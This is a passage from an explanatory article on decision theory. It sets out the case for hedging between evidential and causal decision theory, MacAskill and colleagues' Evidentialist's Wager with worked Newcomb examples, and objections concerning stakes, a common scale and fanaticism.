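In both cases an evidentialist takes one box and a causalist takes both. Yet it seems right to leave the gum in the first case and to take the visible medicine in the second. In the first, a causalist gains only gum by taking both boxes, while an evidentialist expects to lose a million lives. In the second, an evidentialist expects to lose only the gum by taking both. Someone who hedges between the two theories therefore gives the intuitive answer each time.

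The second case needs an almost perfect predictor. If she were right 99% of the time, an evidentialist would expect to save 990,000 lives by taking one box and 1,010,000 by taking both, so the theories would agree that you should take both.

MacAskill and colleagues also ran a study with other researchers and found that people were more likely to take one box when the stakes were higher under EDT than under CDT. They give no figures for the size of the effect.

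However, sensitivity to stakes has another possible explanation. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, think that people doubt the story rather than the decision theory. Nozick stipulates that your choice cannot affect what is in the box, but people may not trust that stipulation when a million dollars is at stake. If the box is on a distant stage, you hear thumping underneath it, and you know that the predictor also works as a magician, it makes sense to take one box because your choice might affect its contents after all.

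A causalist with this suspicion behaves exactly like someone who hedges. In the standard problem, taking one box has the higher CEV if she thinks there is more than about a 0.1% chance that her choice influences the box. A hedger would take one box above the same credence in EDT. The suspicion also explains both gum cases.

Schmidtz and Wright support their explanation with a case that removes the suspicion. You are walking out of the door with the opaque box under your arm when someone offers you the extra $1,000. They think nobody would refuse. An evidentialist would still refuse if the predictor had foreseen this choice too, but the example casts doubt on whether the gum cases reveal any confidence in EDT.

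The next argument for hedging does not depend on how people respond to stakes. Suppose you are 90% confident in EDT, the transparent box holds $980,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. With a 99% accurate predictor, both acts have an EEV of $990,000, but taking both boxes has a CEV $980,000 higher. It seems clear that you should take both. Now suppose you are 90% confident in CDT and the transparent box is empty. Both acts have the same CEV, but taking only the opaque box has an EEV $980,000 higher, so you should take only that box. EDT cannot explain the first choice, and CDT cannot explain the second, because each theory ranks the two acts equally in that case.

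These cases support a weaker conclusion than hedging. You could follow the theory you find more probable and use the other only to break ties, so the less probable theory would never override the more probable one.

The third argument is about the value of learning which decision theory is correct. In a problem that MacAskill and colleagues call Moral Newcomb, the transparent box holds one dose of the cure and the opaque box holds ten doses or none. A time machine has delivered a book from the year 10,000 that proves which decision theory is correct, and it costs $5. An evidentialist would rather take one box without paying for the book first, and a causalist would rather do the same with both boxes, so neither theory ever recommends buying it. But if you are 50% confident in each theory and would otherwise take one box, refusing to spend $5 looks reckless, because there is a 50% chance that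 the book would save you from wasting a dose.

Whether you should buy the book also depends on what your weights mean. You should buy it if they are credences, but you would learn nothing from it if you shared Nozick's view and were sure of your weights. MacAskill and colleagues grant that the arguments from ties and from information show only that what you should do depends in some way on your uncertainty about decision theory. They think it is plausible that anyone who accepts this should also accept hedging.

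### The Evidentialist's Wager

The Wager combines hedging with large numbers of correlated agents:

1. Informed people disagree about decision theory, so you should give EDT some credence.
2. When the theories conflict, you should take into account the stakes under each.
3. Many other agents probably face choices like yours, and your choice is evidence about theirs.
4. If you care about the people those agents could save, the correlation raises the stakes under EDT but not under CDT.
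5. So if there are enough such agents, you should do what an evidentialist would do, even if you think CDT is much more probable.

Suppose the predictor in Moral Newcomb is right 99% of the time. Taking one box has an EEV of 9.9 lives and taking both has one of 1.1, a difference of 8.8. Taking both always has a CEV one life higher. You should therefore take one box if

$$8.8\,c>1-c,$$

which means a credence in EDT above about 10%.

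Now suppose 99 other agents face the same problem, and each is 10 percentage points more likely to take one box if you do. Each one who does can expect to save 8.8 more lives. Together they add 99 × 0.1 × 8.8, or about 87 lives, to the difference in EEV, bringing it to about 96. The difference in CEV is still one life, because your choice does not affect what they do, so a credence of about 1% is now enough.

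With *n* other agents and a shift of *s* for each, the credence you need is

$$c>\frac{1}{1+8.8\,(1+ns)}.$$

| Other agents | Shift for each | Credence in EDT needed to take one box |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.2% |
| 99 | 10 percentage points | 1.03% |
| 1,025 | 1 percentage point | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 percentage point | about 1 in 88,000 |

MacAskill and colleagues think such numbers are conservative. They cite Nick Bostrom's estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10<sup>16</sup> future human lives, and that there could be far more if people settle in space.

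The shift may be tiny, but that matters less if there are many agents. In the opinion-poll model, the shift after you have watched 10,000 people choose is only 1/10,003. If another 100,000 people have yet to choose, together they count for as much as ten perfect twins, which lowers the credence you need to about 1%.

A selfish person can ignore all this. If you want the medicine only for yourself, the doses that people elsewhere receive add nothing to your stakes. The same is true if you care only about your family or country, unless the other agents' choices affect those people. If you value a distant life at a tenth of a nearby one, you need ten times as many distant agents to get the same result.

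The difference is clearest when the two theories are closely matched, as in Gallow's game show. A celebrity who cares only about her own charity's winnings should follow EDT and open one door if she is more than 50% confident in EDT. If 99 similar contestants play for charities that she values just as much, again with a shift of 10 percentage points each, her threshold falls to about 8%.

Cases with distant agents could also help distinguish hedging from the suspicion that Schmidtz and Wright describe. People might suspect that their choice influences a box on a stage, but they are unlikely to suspect that it influences boxes in other galaxies. So if people became more willing to take one box as the number of distant, correlated players increased, doubts about the magician would not explain the change.

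The argument about Moral Newcomb also holds if your credence is in FDT instead of EDT, provided that the other agents share your decision procedure.

### Whether the theories share a scale

Comparing stakes requires a common unit, and finding one is a familiar difficulty in ethics. Suppose you are unsure whether you may push one person off a footbridge to save five. A consequentialist theory and a theory of duties disagree, and you can't work out from either how many lives saved would balance a violated duty.

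MacAskill and colleagues argue that decision theories are easier to compare, because EDT and CDT differ only about which probabilities to use. A decision theory does not determine how much to value a life. If your values come from a moral view, you can put the same numbers into both formulas. If your values have to be inferred from your preferences, MacAskill and colleagues use a mathematical framework by James Joyce that covers both theories. EDT and CDT differ on how to suppose that you perform an act, but they agree when you suppose something trivially true, so both can use the values inferred in that case.

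An opponent might reply that this unfairly favours EDT. Total utilitarians care about the sum of people's welfare and average utilitarians about the average. If you match the two theories in a world with one person, then in a world with a million people, giving everyone an extra unit of welfare counts a million times as much on the total view as on the average view. The total view then nearly always wins, and some philosophers take this as a reason not to match them in that way. Matching EDT and CDT where there are no acausal correlations seems to favour EDT in a similar way.

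MacAskill and colleagues answer that correlations can also lower the stakes under EDT, for example if your only twin gives half as much money to a cause that exactly undoes yours. The scale therefore does not favour EDT by definition. But they consider such cases rare, so EDT still wins nearly every time.

You could instead rescale the theories so that they have equal amounts at stake in every choice. With two options, you would then always follow the more probable theory, however many agents there were. But you would also take both boxes in the first gum case whenever CDT seemed slightly more probable, so anyone persuaded by that case should reject the rescaling. A less drastic alternative is to count causal value 1,000 times as heavily. The Wager would still work with roughly 1,000 times as many agents, because the stakes under EDT grow with the number of agents.

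### Whether EDT deserves any credence

Even one plainly wrong answer may show that EDT is false, and you should not hedge with a theory you know to be false. *An odd decision theory* (Pruss 2025) gives a deadlier version of Coco's case, in which a gene causes people to die horribly one day and also makes them very likely to choose ice cream of flavour A over flavour B. An evidentialist chooses B however much better A tastes, which Pruss calls absurd. Readers who think a craving would remove that correlation can consider John, who pays a dollar to make red lights less alarming.

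Zero credence is harsh, though. Causalists pay for boxes on which they expect to lose money, and followers of FDT choose a box with a visible bomb in it. If one bad verdict were enough to rule out a theory, all three would be ruled out. Zero credence would also mean that no future argument could change your mind, and the Wager requires only a very small credence.

You could also reject EDT outright because of John and still have reason to take one box in Moral Newcomb, since cohesive decision theory and FDT favour that choice too.

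This protects the Wager's verdict about Moral Newcomb, but not the general advice to act as an evidentialist would. Suppose flavour A gives you 1 more unit of utility than flavour B, the horrible death lowers your utility by 1,000,000, and choosing A raises your probability of having the gene by 90 percentage points. If you hedge, you will avoid flavour A whenever your credence in EDT is above about one in 900,000. So a hedger does what Pruss finds absurd, even when she is almost certain that it is pointless. When the stakes are high, hedging does very little to stop people from following EDT's worst verdicts.

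Nozick faced the same problem. In 1969 he thought it absurd to give any weight to the fact that a choice of career indicates an inherited disease, but his later formula gives that fact some weight. He pointed to the Calvinists, whose search for signs of salvation had large effects on history. Their example shows that such signs can motivate people, but not that they are good reasons for acting.

### When a tiny credence decides

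Suppose the transparent box in Moral Newcomb holds nine doses instead of one. Taking one box still has the higher EEV, but only by 0.8 lives, while taking both has a CEV nine lives higher. If no other agents are involved, you would need to be about 92% confident in EDT to take one box. If there are 100 million other agents, and your choice is evidence that makes each of them one percentage point more likely to choose the same way, a credence of about one in 89,000 is enough. Someone who is 99.99% confident in CDT would then take one box and let nine people die whom she could certainly have saved.

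Philosophers call this sort of result *fanaticism*, because a tiny probability of enormous value outweighs a large and nearly certain benefit. MacAskill and colleagues initially recommend hedging when your credences in the two theories "aren't very different". But their worked example uses credences of 1% and 99%, and they accept that in an infinite universe any credence above zero can be enough to decide the choice. The argument has received little published discussion. The PhilArchive record for *The Evidentialist's Wager* lists two later papers that cite it, one from 2023 on infinite value and risk and one from 2024 on fanaticism.

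One response is that ordinary expected value also lets tiny probabilities decide a choice when the stakes are large enough. If a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives outweighs saving nine for certain, a one-in-a-million credence in EDT can matter in the same way. You could avoid both results by limiting how much value further lives can add, but then you would no longer care about each distant life as much as a nearby one. You could also ignore credences below some cut-off. That would stop EDT from deciding the choices of someone nearly certain of CDT, but few people have good grounds for such certainty while philosophers remain so divided.

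One-boxing in the original version of Moral Newcomb does not require fanaticism from people with moderate doubts. Someone who is 5% confident in EDT should take one box if there are just 12 other agents with a shift of 10 percentage points each. The fanaticism objection is much stronger when one-boxing means leaving nine certain doses behind than when it means leaving one.

You could also always follow the theory you find most probable, a rule known as My Favorite Theory. This prevents a tiny credence from deciding your choice, but it also ignores a credence of 49%. You would risk a million lives for a stick of gum if a theory you found 51% likely recommended it. MacAskill and Ord (2018) reject this rule in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, which is about uncertainty over ethics and other norms. They argue that, where possible, you should weight what each theory recommends by your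 credence in it.

But you might also be unsure whether to hedge. If you give some credence to hedging and some to My Favorite Theory, you need a further theory to tell you how to act on that uncertainty, and then another for your doubts about the further theory. Nozick saw a similar problem with his own formula, since anyone who is not fully confident in a mixture of principles seems to need to add the alternatives to the mixture too. It is also unclear in what sense you ought to hedge. In ethics, you can say that you morally ought to do what the true theory requires and rationally ought to hedge, but EDT and CDT are already theories of what you rationally ought to do. MacAskill and colleagues leave both problems open. They argue only that if you ought to hedge and you are altruistic, you should generally do what an evidentialist would do.
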